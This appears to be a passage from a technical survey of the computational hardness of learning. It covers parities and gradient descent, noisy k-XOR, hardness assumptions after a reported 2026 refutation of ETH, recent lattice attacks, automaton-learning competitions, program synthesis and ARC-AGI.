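A neural network trained by *gradient descent* starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces its average error. The gradient, which determines this direction, is an average over examples, so each step amounts to a set of statistical queries. The gradient is nearly the same for most parities, so small errors in measuring it hide the difference between them.

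Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, describe two gaps in this explanation. First, the proof for statistical queries allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas the errors in a measured gradient are random. Second, the proof shows only that for each algorithm some parity is hard, so it does not explain why standard training methods fail in practice on one particular parity, such as the parity of all the attributes, even for a moderate number of attributes.

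A fixed parity cannot be hard for every algorithm, because one algorithm outputs that parity without looking at the data. Shoshani and Shamir therefore analyze a specific kind of training. Their network has one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the attributes plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights start as random Gaussian numbers, and every training step adds a little Gaussian noise to them. The network can represent the parity of a subset S exactly with |S| + 1 hidden units, so if it fails to learn the parity, the cause must be the training.

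They measure success by the average product of the network's output and the correct label, which is 1 if the network computes the parity exactly and 0 if it has learned nothing. For any fixed S that is large enough, the average after training is almost certainly within

$$e^{-|S|/18}$$

of 0, unless the number of steps or another parameter is exponentially large in |S|.

The reason is that the gradient is usually too small to guide training. For each hidden unit, the gradient depends on how strongly the parity correlates with the event that the unit's weighted sum is positive. If the weights point in a random direction and the sum has no added constant, the average square of this correlation is below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. For a parity on 100 attributes, the correlation is typically less than 1/100,000. The noise in each step is then much larger than the gradient, so training amounts to a random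 walk. A few directions give a much stronger correlation, such as equal weights on the attributes in $S$ and 0 elsewhere, but a random walk is very unlikely to find them.

The theorem's constants are too large to explain the failures people see in practice. With 1,000 hidden units, 2,200 attributes, noise of variance 1 and a million steps, the theorem covers only parities on more than about 2,160 attributes. It also assumes a particular loss function and Gaussian noise. Shoshani and Shamir cite earlier work showing that gradient training can learn any parity if the architecture and starting weights are specially designed to make the network carry out Gaussian elimination. The obstacle therefore comes from combining gradient training with ordinary networks and random starting weights.

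### Equations with few variables

The inputs so far have contained about n/2 ones, so each equation has involved about half of the unknowns. In *noisy k-XOR*, also called sparse LPN, each equation involves exactly k randomly chosen unknowns, while the target may include any number of attributes. These equations are simpler, but when k is at least 3, finding the target efficiently can require many more of them than are needed to determine it.

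At a constant noise rate, some constant multiple of n equations contains enough information to find an assignment that correlates with the target. *Hypergraph cycle enumeration for efficient inference of planted k-XOR with smooth trade-off* (Babakhani, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) reports that for even k of at least 4, no known polynomial-time algorithm works with far fewer than $n^{k/2}$ equations. For k = 4 and n = 10,000, that is 100 million equations, compared with some multiple of 10,000.

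Their own method looks for small sets of equations in which all but two unknowns cancel. If k = 4, two equations that share three unknowns are such a set. Adding them gives a noisy statement about whether the two remaining unknowns are equal. The method collects these statements in an n × n table and extracts the assignment that fits them best. Using larger sets reduces the number of equations needed but takes longer. In an experiment with 50 unknowns, k = 4 and sets of six equations, the method took about five minutes, while an established method at the same level took five and a half hours.

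Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, quantified the trade-off between time and data. An algorithm that runs in about $n^D$ steps can find the target from a number of equations proportional to

$$\frac{n^{k/2}}{D^{k/2-1}(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

For k = 4, doubling D halves the number of equations needed but squares the running time. The proof requires D to be a multiple of k and at most a tenth of log n/log log n, so for k = 4 it covers only n above 10⁹⁰. Mao also showed that with substantially fewer equations, no polynomial of degree D in the data can distinguish noisy equations from ones whose labels are coin tosses. Theorists often take such a result as a sign that no algorithm running in time about $n^D$ can do so either. This is a heuristic, not a theorem, and it becomes unreliable when the noise rate shrinks as n grows.

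Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, summarizes what is known in that case. The number of equations is $n^a$ and the noise rate is $n^{-b}$, so a larger $a$ means more data and a larger $b$ means less noise. The task is to distinguish real equations from equations with coin-toss labels in $n^{O(k)}$ time. With unlimited time, $2n$ equations are enough.

The algorithms on the map all look for a *cycle*, a set of equations in which every unknown appears an even number of times. For k = 3, the sums x₁ + x₂ + x₃, x₁ + x₄ + x₅, x₂ + x₄ + x₆ and x₃ + x₅ + x₆ form a cycle, because each unknown appears twice. With correct labels, the four labels must add up to 0. If a cycle contains far fewer than 1/η = $n^b$ equations, its labels are probably all correct and so still add up to 0, whereas coin tosses do so only half the time. The problem is easy in four regions,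 where known algorithms find such a cycle quickly:

- **a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1.** Any n + 1 equations contain a cycle, and Gaussian elimination finds it. The noise is low enough for a cycle this long to be useful.
- **a ≥ k/2, for any b above 0.** By the birthday paradox, two equations probably involve exactly the same k unknowns, and they form a cycle of length two.
- **a > b + k(1−b), for b between 0 and 1.** Choose $n^b$ of the unknowns and keep only equations that involve no others. More than $n^b$ equations remain, so Gaussian elimination finds a cycle among them.
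- **a > b + (k−1)(1−b), for b between 0 and 1.** Choose $n^b$ unknowns and keep the equations that involve exactly two others. Treat each equation as an edge that joins those two. Short cycles in a graph are easy to find, and adding up the equations along one cancels all the unknowns outside the chosen set. Gaussian elimination then combines these sums.

Bangachev obtained the last region by extending Noga Alon and Uriel Feige's algorithm for k = 3. This region contains the previous one because allowing two outside unknowns keeps many more equations.

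Suppose k = 4 and b = 0.8. For n = 10,000, the noise rate is about 0.06%, and a useful cycle must be shorter than about 1,600 equations. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| a | Equations for n = 10,000 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | 10,000 to 63,000 | The data suffice, but there are no cycles short enough |
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 63,000 to 400,000 | Short cycles exist, but nobody knows how to find them quickly |
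| 1.4 to 1.6 | 400,000 to 2.5 million | Keeping equations with two outside unknowns works |
| 1.6 to 2 | 2.5 million to 100 million | Keeping equations with no outside unknowns also works |
| 2 or more | 100 million or more | Two equations with the same unknowns are also likely |

For a between 1 and 1.4, nobody has found a fast algorithm or good evidence that none exists. An algorithm for the lower part of this range would have to do something other than find cycles, since even a perfect method of finding them would not help there. The block algorithm for LPN works without short cycles by collecting very many long ones, but that takes far more than $n^{O(k)}$ time.

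The usual heuristics don't help predict where the problem is hard. Low-degree polynomials suggest that it is hard at every noise level when a is below k/2 (here, 2), yet two of the algorithms succeed below that point. Both use Gaussian elimination, which low-degree polynomials can't reproduce. Bangachev therefore poses the open problem of either finding a heuristic that is consistent with all four algorithms and predicts where the problem is hard, or showing that the whole unknown region is easy.

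## What the proofs of hardness assume

Many of the results so far carry a condition such as "unless RP = NP" or "if LWE takes nearly exponential time". These proofs show that learning is at least as hard as some other problem, but nobody has proved that the other problem is hard. Limits on the number of examples and lower bounds for a single kind of algorithm, such as the bound on statistical queries, don't depend on such a condition.

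| Evidence | A learning result based on it | What it doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP | No fast learner that must answer with a 3-term DNF can learn 3-term DNFs | Fast learners that answer in another form, or that work on typical distributions |
| Some problem is hard on random instances | No fast learner of any form can learn juntas on log N of N attributes | A fast algorithm for the random instances, which might exist even if P ≠ NP |
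| One kind of algorithm fails | Statistical queries can't find parities | Every other kind of algorithm |

P ≠ NP is the safest of these assumptions. If it were false, fast algorithms would exist for LPN, LWE and every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Assuming that random instances of a particular problem are hard is riskier, because a fast algorithm for that problem alone would refute the assumption.

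Different assumptions about random instances also give different hardness results. Vardi surveys what they imply for improper learning of DNFs on N attributes. If no fast algorithm can certify that random K-SAT formulas are unsatisfiable, DNFs are hard to learn once the number of terms grows faster than log N. If certain pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits, DNFs are hard to learn whenever the number of terms grows with N, however slowly. Learning DNFs is also hard if sparse LPN is hard.

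Hardness for improper learners usually comes from random instances because learning a rule is closely tied to distinguishing its labels from coin tosses. The proof about pseudorandom functions used a learner to distinguish the two. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes theorems in the other direction, which show that an algorithm for distinguishing them can be turned into a learner. In the agnostic version, the algorithm must distinguish coin tosses from labels that some rule in H predicts better than chance, and the resulting learner works on the same distribution of inputs.

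Given the inputs, a short program can reproduce labels that come from a simple rule, but almost no list of random labels has such a program. If NP problems were easy on average, an algorithm could estimate the length of the shortest fast program that reproduces a list of labels well enough to tell the two kinds apart. Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima used this idea in 2021 to show that an efficient algorithm could then learn all small circuits, even in the agnostic setting, whenever a fast program can generate the inputs. So a proof that improper learning is hard on such inputs would also prove that some NP problems are hard on average, which nobody knows how to derive from P ≠ NP.

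### The barrier for improper learning

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 why a proof based on P ≠ NP alone would be surprising. Their argument concerns *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate.

A reduction from SAT to improper learning would have to work with any successful learner, including one built from an algorithm that inverts functions. Such a learner treats its training data as the output of a function whose input describes a rule. Inverting that function recovers a rule that could have produced the labels, and with enough examples this rule will be accurate. The reduction would then solve SAT using only the ability to invert functions. This would prove that if SAT is hard in the worst case, then one-way functions of a weak kind exist, which cryptographers have wanted to prove for decades.

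If the reduction were one of several standard kinds that fix all their training sets in advance, it would also give quick interactive proofs that a formula has *no* satisfying assignment, and the polynomial hierarchy would therefore collapse.

The result that Blanc and colleagues derived from RP ≠ NP avoids the barrier because it applies only to learners with O(log n) examples. The learner in the barrier argument inverts a function to find a rule that fits the data. With so few labels, many rules fit, and the one it finds may be wrong, so the learner fails and the argument does not apply. The restriction on examples also limits the theorem, because the family built from SAT becomes easy to learn when data are plentiful. As far as anyone knows, RP ≠ NP is compatible with efficient improper learning of every small circuit from polynomially many examples.

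### Planted clique and low-degree polynomials

When theorists can't find a reduction, they often look for evidence that broad classes of algorithm fail. The usual test case is *planted clique*. It starts with a random graph on n vertices, where a coin toss decides whether an edge joins each pair. Adding every missing edge among about k randomly chosen vertices then makes them a *clique*. The task is to find the clique, or just to tell whether one was planted.

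For large n, the largest clique that occurs by chance in a random graph has about 2 log₂ n vertices, so a planted clique has to be bigger than that to stand out. At n = 10,000 the formula gives 27, though the true figure is closer to 21. A search can find a planted clique above this size in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which is more than polynomial. Noga Alon, Michael Krivelevich and Benny Sudakov gave a polynomial-time algorithm in 1998, but it needs a clique of about √n vertices, or 100 in this example. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for much smaller cliques.

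The *low-degree method* predicts the threshold at √n. It assigns +1 to each pair of vertices with an edge and −1 to each pair without one. A test for the clique can be any polynomial of degree at most D in these numbers. For example, their sum has degree 1 and is equivalent to counting edges. A test's score is the amount by which a planted clique raises the polynomial's average value, divided by the polynomial's standard deviation in graphs without a planted clique.

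We can calculate the best possible score exactly. Take a set S of pairs and multiply their numbers. Without a planted clique, these products average 0 and are uncorrelated with one another, just as parities are. With one, the product still averages 0 unless every vertex that S touches belongs to the clique, in which case it is 1. If each vertex joins the clique with probability k/n and S touches v(S) vertices, the average is $(k/n)^{v(S)}$. The square of the best score is therefore

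$$\sum_{1\le |S|\le D}\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2v(S)}.$$

There are about n²/2 single pairs, and each contributes (k/n)⁴, for a total of k⁴/(2n²). With 10,000 vertices, edge counting gives these scores:

| Clique size k | Extra edges on average | Score in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 225 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 0.7 |
| 300 | 22,500 | 6.4 |

More generally, the sets that touch v vertices contribute a total of about $(k^2/n)^v$, times a factor that does not depend on n. If k grows faster than √n, the score grows without limit. If k is, say, $n^{0.49}$, each of these contributions shrinks as n grows, and the sum stays bounded even when D is a constant times log n. As with noisy k-XOR, theorists take this as a sign, though not a proof, that no polynomial-time algorithm can find such a clique.

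### Where the prediction fails

The method can fail badly on parities with correct labels. Suppose we have m examples and want to know whether their labels come from a random parity or from coin tosses. Gaussian elimination can distinguish the two cases once m is slightly larger than n, because the equations almost never have a solution when the labels are coin tosses.

A low-degree polynomial again has to work with products, this time of labels and attributes. The average of such a product is 0 for nearly every target. It differs from 0 only if, for every label in the product, the attributes taken from that example are exactly the ones in the target. At most one of the 2ⁿ parities meets this condition, so averaged over all targets the product is at most $2^{-n}$. With 100 attributes and 200 examples, the data consist of 20,200 numbers, so there are fewer than $20{,}201^D$ products of degree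 up to D. The square of the best score is less than

$$20{,}201^D \times 2^{-200},$$

which is below 1 for every D up to 13. In general, the degree has to grow at least in proportion to n/log n, and the method predicts that the problem takes exponential time. Gaussian elimination solves this one in about two million steps. It can do so because each step depends on the results of earlier ones, and writing its final answer as a polynomial in the original data takes a very high degree.

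Defenders of the method reply that it should apply only to problems with some noise. A single wrong label makes Gaussian elimination fail, while changing 1% of the edges in a graph barely affects the known algorithms for planted clique. With a constant noise rate, the parity problem becomes LPN, which the method predicts is hard, as most theorists believe.

The low-degree method can make wrong predictions even for noisy problems. When the noise rate shrinks as n grows, Gaussian elimination on well-chosen equations still beats the method's prediction for noisy k-XOR, as Bangachev's map showed. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) mentions counterexamples that other researchers built from error-correcting codes, where a good decoder recovers the hidden message despite many errors. The method is most convincing for problems like planted clique, which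 have no obvious algebraic structure.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

ETH was a much stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, and theorists used it to prove specific lower bounds on running time instead of just "more than polynomial". OpenAI announced a refutation of ETH on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic released an independent one dated the same day. Both refutations give algorithms with the running time given earlier, $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, that count a formula's satisfying assignments as well as deciding whether there are any. If the number of clauses is at most a constant times n, OpenAI's bound improves to $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. The proof checker Lean has verified a version with a weaker but still subexponential bound, and Szeider confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result.

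Dias and Lima use the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", which has five satisfying assignments, to explain one of the two methods in OpenAI's paper. Each clause has the value 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two values and adding up the products over all eight assignments gives 5. The clauses share x₂, so we can't count their solutions separately.

Now suppose we replace x₂ in the second clause with (1−T)x₂ + Tx₃. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause contains only x₃, so the two clauses share no variables. The first has three solutions and the second has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the total follows the straight line 5 − 2T. From the line's value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1, we can calculate the original total of 5 at T = 0.

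For a large formula, the line becomes a curve of higher degree. The algorithm calculates the curve's height and rates of change at several values of T where the formula nearly splits into small groups of variables. The groups still share some totals, such as how many variables in another group are true, so the algorithm tries every combination of those totals. Counting within a group takes time exponential in the group's size, but that size is a shrinking fraction of n as n grows. OpenAI's other method combines small tables of numbers along a network and gives the slightly better running time stated above.

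The savings appear only for enormous formulas. OpenAI's paper doesn't state the constant hidden in the O notation of its general bound. Dias and Lima calculated that this bound would beat trying all 2ⁿ assignments only above about 10³² variables if the constant were 2, and only above about 10¹²⁶ if it were 3. They also extracted the constants from the proof for formulas with few clauses per variable, where the guarantee beats exhaustive search only if the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

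Szeider's threshold for the network method is $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, below which the algorithm is plain exhaustive search. The threshold for the curve method is $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a simpler, 18-page refutation, which they describe as elementary and self-contained, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. None of these results settles P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026. A polynomial-time algorithm would need an exponent proportional to log n, but the new exponent is almost as large as n.

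### What can replace it

Brunner and colleagues want to go back to the 1990 hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* (SH). In its original form, SH rules out SAT algorithms that take $2^{L^{1-\gamma}}$ steps on formulas of length L, for any constant γ > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it, because they divide n by roughly √log n, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Brunner and colleagues show that their results also hold under a version of SH that covers randomized algorithms, as learning theory requires.

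SH preserves more or less of an old lower bound depending on the size of the reduction. Suppose a reduction turns a 3-SAT formula with M variables into a learning problem with n attributes.

- If n is about $2^{\sqrt{M}}$, ETH implied that learning takes $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ steps. SH still implies that it takes more than $n^{(\log n)^{1-\gamma}}$ steps for every γ > 0, so almost nothing is lost.
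- If n is about $2^{M/\log M}$, ETH implied $n^{\Omega(\log\log n)}$ steps. SH implies nothing, because it allows an algorithm to solve the formula in the time it takes just to write down the learning problem.

Some results in learning theory have exponents of this smaller kind. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023) cites a theorem by Koch, Strassle and Tan that, under randomized ETH, no learner that must answer with a DNF can learn decision trees of size s in $n^{\tilde{O}(\log\log s)}$ steps. Their proof no longer establishes this bound, and SH may be too weak to restore it.

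Xiaoyu Li addressed these losses three days after OpenAI's announcement, in *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* As Brunner and colleagues describe it, Li proposes a family of hypotheses, one for each constant c > 0. Each states that no randomized algorithm solves SAT on formulas of length L in

$$2^{L/(\log L)^c}$$

steps. The new algorithms refute the hypothesis for every c below 1/2, while those with c of at least 1/2 remain open. Li's hypotheses can preserve logarithmic factors that SH loses. They are also riskier, because a modest improvement to the algorithms could refute more of them, while SH would fail only if someone saved a fixed power of L.

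Other replacements are about cliques instead of formulas. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares two of them. Szeider's *k × k Clique Hypothesis* is about graphs whose vertices form a grid with k rows and k columns. It states that no algorithm can decide in $2^{o(k\log k)}$ steps whether such a graph has a clique with one vertex from each row. Trying every choice of vertices takes $k^k = 2^{k\log k}$ steps, so the hypothesis means that no algorithm is much faster than that.

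*FPT ≠ W[1]* is a weaker assumption. It states that no algorithm finds cliques of size k among n vertices in F(k)·nᶜ steps, for any computable function F and any exponent c that doesn't depend on k. Szeider's hypothesis implies this and also rules out $F(k)\,n^{o(k)}$ steps. The lost $n^{\Omega(k)}$ bound for learning k-juntas has the same form, so a reduction from clique might restore it. Nobody knows whether SH follows from FPT ≠ W[1], and the obvious ways of encoding a clique problem as a formula don't prove it.

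### How LPN and LWE stand

The cryptographic assumptions have a different basis from ETH. LPN is stated for a random parity, but choosing the parity at random doesn't make the problem easier. If an algorithm can find random parities from noisy labels, we can use it to find any particular parity s. We choose a random parity r and add its output on each input to that input's label, modulo 2. The results are noisy labels for s + r, which is a uniformly random parity, so the algorithm finds s + r, and subtracting r gives s. LPN is therefore equally hard for every parity, and only the inputs and the noise have to be random.

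LWE is hard on random inputs if a problem about lattices is hard for quantum computers in the worst case. A *lattice* is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, made by adding and subtracting whole multiples of some basic vectors. Finding even an approximately shortest nonzero vector in a lattice seems to be hard when n is large. Regev proved that an algorithm that solves LWE on random samples would give a quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in *every* lattice. Vardi's assumptions follow if these lattice problems take exponential time on quantum computers.

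This is stronger support than LPN has, but it doesn't show that hardness follows from P ≠ NP. The approximations in Regev's proof are loose enough that these lattice problems are almost certainly not NP-hard, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if they were.

LWE has faced two kinds of attack since September 2026. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) proves that, for some choices of the modulus q and the size of the errors, an ordinary computer can distinguish LWE samples from random ones in $2^{\Theta(n/\ln\ln n)}$ steps, using only slightly more than n samples. Vardi's bounds for juntas and decision trees rely on a different choice of these parameters.

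| | Modulus q | Size of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Vardi's assumption | n² | about √n |
| Han and colleagues, small errors | a prime near a fixed power of n above √n | smaller than any fixed power of n |
| Han and colleagues, large modulus | a prime near $e^{(\ln n)^{1+\eta}}$ for a constant η > 0, which exceeds every fixed power of n | any fixed power of n |

The algorithm doesn't refute either version of Vardi's assumption, because Vardi's errors are too large for the small-error case and the modulus is too small for the other. Extending the algorithm to these parameters would refute the stronger version, which rules out every algorithm that takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps. The near-matching bound for juntas on log N attributes would then rest on a false assumption. An extension wouldn't refute the weaker version, which rules out only $2^{O(n^\beta)}$ steps for some β below 1, because n/ln ln n eventually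 exceeds $n^\beta$. It therefore wouldn't affect the result that juntas on fewer than log N attributes are hard to learn in polynomial time or, for the same reason, the hardness results for halfspaces with Massart noise.

The other attack uses a quantum computer and applies to *structured* versions of LWE. In ordinary LWE, each sample has its own random list of n numbers, whereas in Ring-LWE one random list provides n samples. To make each new list, every number moves one place to the right, and the number that wraps around changes sign. With n = 4, the list 1, 2, 3, 4 is followed by −4, 1, 2, 3 and then −3, −4, 1, 2. Module-LWE combines several such blocks. The repetition makes keys much smaller, which is why the US cryptographic standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use it.

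On November 30, Anthropic released a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in *quasi-polynomial* time (n raised to a power of log n). According to the paper's title, as given in Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the result is limited to modules "of Small Rank Over Power-of-Two Cyclotomic Rings". The lists in the example above come from such a ring.

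The algorithm does not threaten the current standards. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports an estimate by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, that breaking them this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits. Older attacks require far less computation but are still too slow to be practical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), CIRG says it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but leaves open whether they will reduce the computation needed to break systems in use.

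Vardi's proof relies on unstructured LWE, in which each sample has its own independent random list, and assumes that the problem is hard for ordinary computers. According to CIRG, Anthropic found no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. Other papers in the same release strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. Aaronson, who had long questioned the use of structured lattices, expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured LWE and accept its larger keys.

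No comparable attack on LPN has appeared, but until recently less depended on its hardness. The US standards agency NIST has chosen a system called HQC as a backup in case lattice-based systems are broken. HQC relies on the difficulty of decoding a structured kind of random code. This problem is a close relative of LPN in which, as in Ring-LWE, one random list provides many equations.

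## Learning automata and programs from a handful of examples

Competitions have measured how well algorithms learn in practice when the space of rules is huge and the examples are few, a question the hardness proofs leave open. Some of the earliest competitions used finite automata.

A *finite automaton* has a fixed number of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the symbol it reads determine its next state, and the state it ends in determines the string's label. For example, a two-state automaton that switches states on every 1 and stays in the same state on every 0 can detect whether a string of any length contains an odd number of 1s.

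Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labeled strings is NP-hard. Leonard Pitt and Manfred Warmuth later showed that even finding one whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest is NP-hard. Letting the learner output something other than an automaton doesn't help in the worst case either, because Kearns and Valiant's argument, which assumes that RSA is hard to break, also applies to automata.

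Random automata seem easier to learn. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, 1998) describes an algorithm from 1973 that always finds the smallest automaton if it gets the label of every string up to a certain length. Lang found in 1992 that the algorithm often finds a close approximation of the automaton from a small share of those strings, as long as both the automaton and the strings are random.

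### State merging

The 1973 algorithm starts with a tree that has one state for every prefix of a training string, which amounts to memorizing the data. It then shrinks the tree by merging pairs of states. When two states merge, the states they reach on a 0 must also merge, as must the states they reach on a 1, and so on down the tree. The algorithm rejects any merge that would combine a state labeled 0 with a state labeled 1.

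Suppose the target is the automaton that detects an odd number of 1s. The empty string, 0, 11 and 101 have label 0, while 1 and 111 have label 1. The tree has a state for each of these six strings and an unlabeled state for 10. Merging the states for the empty string and 11 forces the states for 1 and 111 to merge as well. The labels match in both pairs, so this merge passes two comparisons. Merging the states for 0 and 10 would be a mistake, because 10 contains an odd number of 1s and 0 does not. But 10 has no label and no training string continues from 0, so nothing in the data contradicts the merge.

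Each merge restricts the later ones, so an early mistake can ruin the result. Rodney Price's *evidence-driven state merging*, or EDSM, scores every possible merge by the number of label comparisons it passes and carries out the one with the highest score. In the example, EDSM first merges the states for the empty string and 11, which scores 2, while the mistaken merge scores 0. It continues this way and reaches the correct two-state automaton from six examples.

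### The Abbadingo One competition

Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter set up the Abbadingo One competition in 1997 to test the effects of automaton size and sparse data separately. They generated random automata with about 64, 128, 256 and 512 states and offered three official training sets for each size. Contestants had to label 1,800 new strings with at least 99% accuracy. The server reported only whether they had passed, so nobody could tune a program to the test.

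The table gives the number of training strings in each problem. The second column is an estimate of how many labels it takes just to single out one automaton of that size. For example, there are about 2⁵⁴² automata with 64 states, so a learner needs at least 542 yes/no labels.

| States | Minimum by counting | Sparse data | Medium data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 542 | 1,521 (solved) | 2,499 (solved) | 3,478 (solved) |
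| 128 | 1,211 | 4,382 (unsolved) | 7,553 (solved) | 10,723 (solved) |
| 256 | 2,676 | 11,255 (unsolved) | 19,834 (solved) | 28,413 (solved) |
| 512 | 5,862 | 32,500 (unsolved) | 60,000 (solved) | 87,500 (solved) |

Hugues Juillé solved four of the smaller problems with a parallel search that was too slow for the larger ones. EDSM then solved the remaining problems in the medium and dense columns. Juillé solved the smallest sparse problem by combining EDSM with a search over its first few merges. No one had solved the other three sparse problems when the competition ended, although each supplied at least 3.6 times the counting minimum.

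Sparse training data reduced EDSM's accuracy far more than the size of the automaton did. After the competition, Lang and colleagues ran EDSM on 100 new random problems of each kind. For automata with 512 states, the median error was 0.04% with 60,000 training strings and 50%, no better than guessing, with 32,500.

Price's reasoning explains the sudden collapse. Suppose a mistaken merge has a one-half chance of passing each comparison, and so a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. A learner needs at most 65 merges to build a 64-state automaton. If each merge has passed ten comparisons, the probability that all are correct is about 94%, but if each has passed five, it is about 13%. In the 64-state problems, the best first merge passed 19 comparisons with dense data, 13 with medium data and 5 with sparse data.

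The unsolved problems look like a computational-statistical gap, but the counting minimum doesn't guarantee that the data determine the automaton, and nobody has proved that fast algorithms must fail on these problems. Later work has made some progress. In *Learning DFAs by Evolving Short Sequences of Merges*, Guillaumier and Abela search for a good opening sequence of merges, let EDSM complete the rest, and prefer the openings that lead to the smallest automata. This finds the target considerably more often than EDSM alone.

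### Automata from noisy labels

State merging works poorly when some labels are wrong, because one conflict is enough to reject a merge. If noise flips 10% of the labels, two labels that should match do so 82% of the time, and a correct merge that requires ten comparisons is accepted about 14% of the time. More comparisons make a merge more trustworthy when the labels are clean, but they make the learner more likely to reject a correct merge when the labels are noisy.

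The organizers of a 2004 contest at the GECCO conference flipped 10% of the training labels. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (2016) reports that an evolutionary algorithm by Simon Lucas and Jeff Reynolds later beat every entry by a clear margin. Their paper, *Learning deterministic finite automata with a smart state labeling evolutionary algorithm*, explains that the program searches only for the transitions between states, then gives each state the label that most of the training strings ending there have. If twenty strings end in a state, 10% noise produces a wrong majority or a tie less than once in 100,000 times.

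According to *A more bio-plausible approach to the evolutionary inference of finite state machines*, evolutionary learners cope better with noisy data than merging heuristics do, but their performance drops as the target grows, so the size of the search remains a problem.

### Enumerating programs

Suppose a small programming language has 50 primitives, such as "reverse the list" or "add one to each number", and the target program is built by choosing a primitive six times. There are 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰, programs of that length. A learner that enumerates them runs each one on the example inputs and keeps those that produce the right outputs.

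Suppose the learner has solved similar tasks before and can guess from the examples which primitives are likely. If this learned prior gives each correct choice probability 1/2, a random draw gets all six right with probability 1/64, so the learner finds the program in 64 draws on average. If the learner instead tries programs in order of decreasing probability, it finds the program within 64 tries, because at most 64 programs can each have probability 1/64 or more.

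The prior also reduces the number of examples. Six free choices among 50 primitives take 33.9 bits, while six choices that each have probability 1/2 under the prior take 6 bits. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the earlier bound for programs falls from 265 examples to 72.

A bad prior can be worse than none. If it gives one of the six correct choices a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/2, the search takes 32,000 draws on average. If it does this for all six, the search takes 10¹⁸ draws, which is 64 million times the number of programs. If any correct choice has probability 0, the search never succeeds. The learner can limit this damage by picking a primitive uniformly at random for 10% of its choices. When the prior gives every correct choice a probability of 1/2, this raises the average from 64 draws to 117. When the prior rules out one correct choice, the learner still succeeds in about 26,500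 draws.

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, learns both a prior and a better language. It repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of training tasks, with a neural network suggesting which primitives to try.
2. It looks for pieces that recur in its solutions and adds them to the language as new primitives, provided that this shortens the language and the solutions taken together.
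3. It trains the network on its own solutions and on made-up tasks, which it creates by writing random programs and running them. It knows the answers to these tasks because it started from the programs.

New primitives can make solutions shorter. If a program needs twelve choices among 50 primitives, there are 2.4 × 10²⁰ candidates. If it consists of the same four-step piece used three times, and that piece becomes the 51st primitive, the program needs only three choices and there are 132,651 candidates. But new primitives also add options to every choice. Adding 100 primitives to the original 50 multiplies the number of six-step programs by 729, with no benefit on a task that needs none of the new ones. Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder on 60 laws and identities from physics. It first invented building blocks such as the inner product of two vectors, and after eight rounds it could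 express 93% of the laws and identities.

A language model trained on human code can supply a much broader prior. The simplest method is to sample many programs from it and keep those that fit the examples. If one in a thousand of its programs is right, 2,995 samples will include a right one 95% of the time. The model can also use a program's failures to repair it, which helps greatly if they show which part is wrong. In the language with 50 primitives, a learner that could check each of a program's six choices separately would need only about 300 random draws, even without a prior. Failures don't help in this way with a parity rule, because a nearly correct guess still predicts no better than chance.

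### ARC-AGI

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known test of finding rules from a few examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. A task usually shows three to five pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colors. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right.

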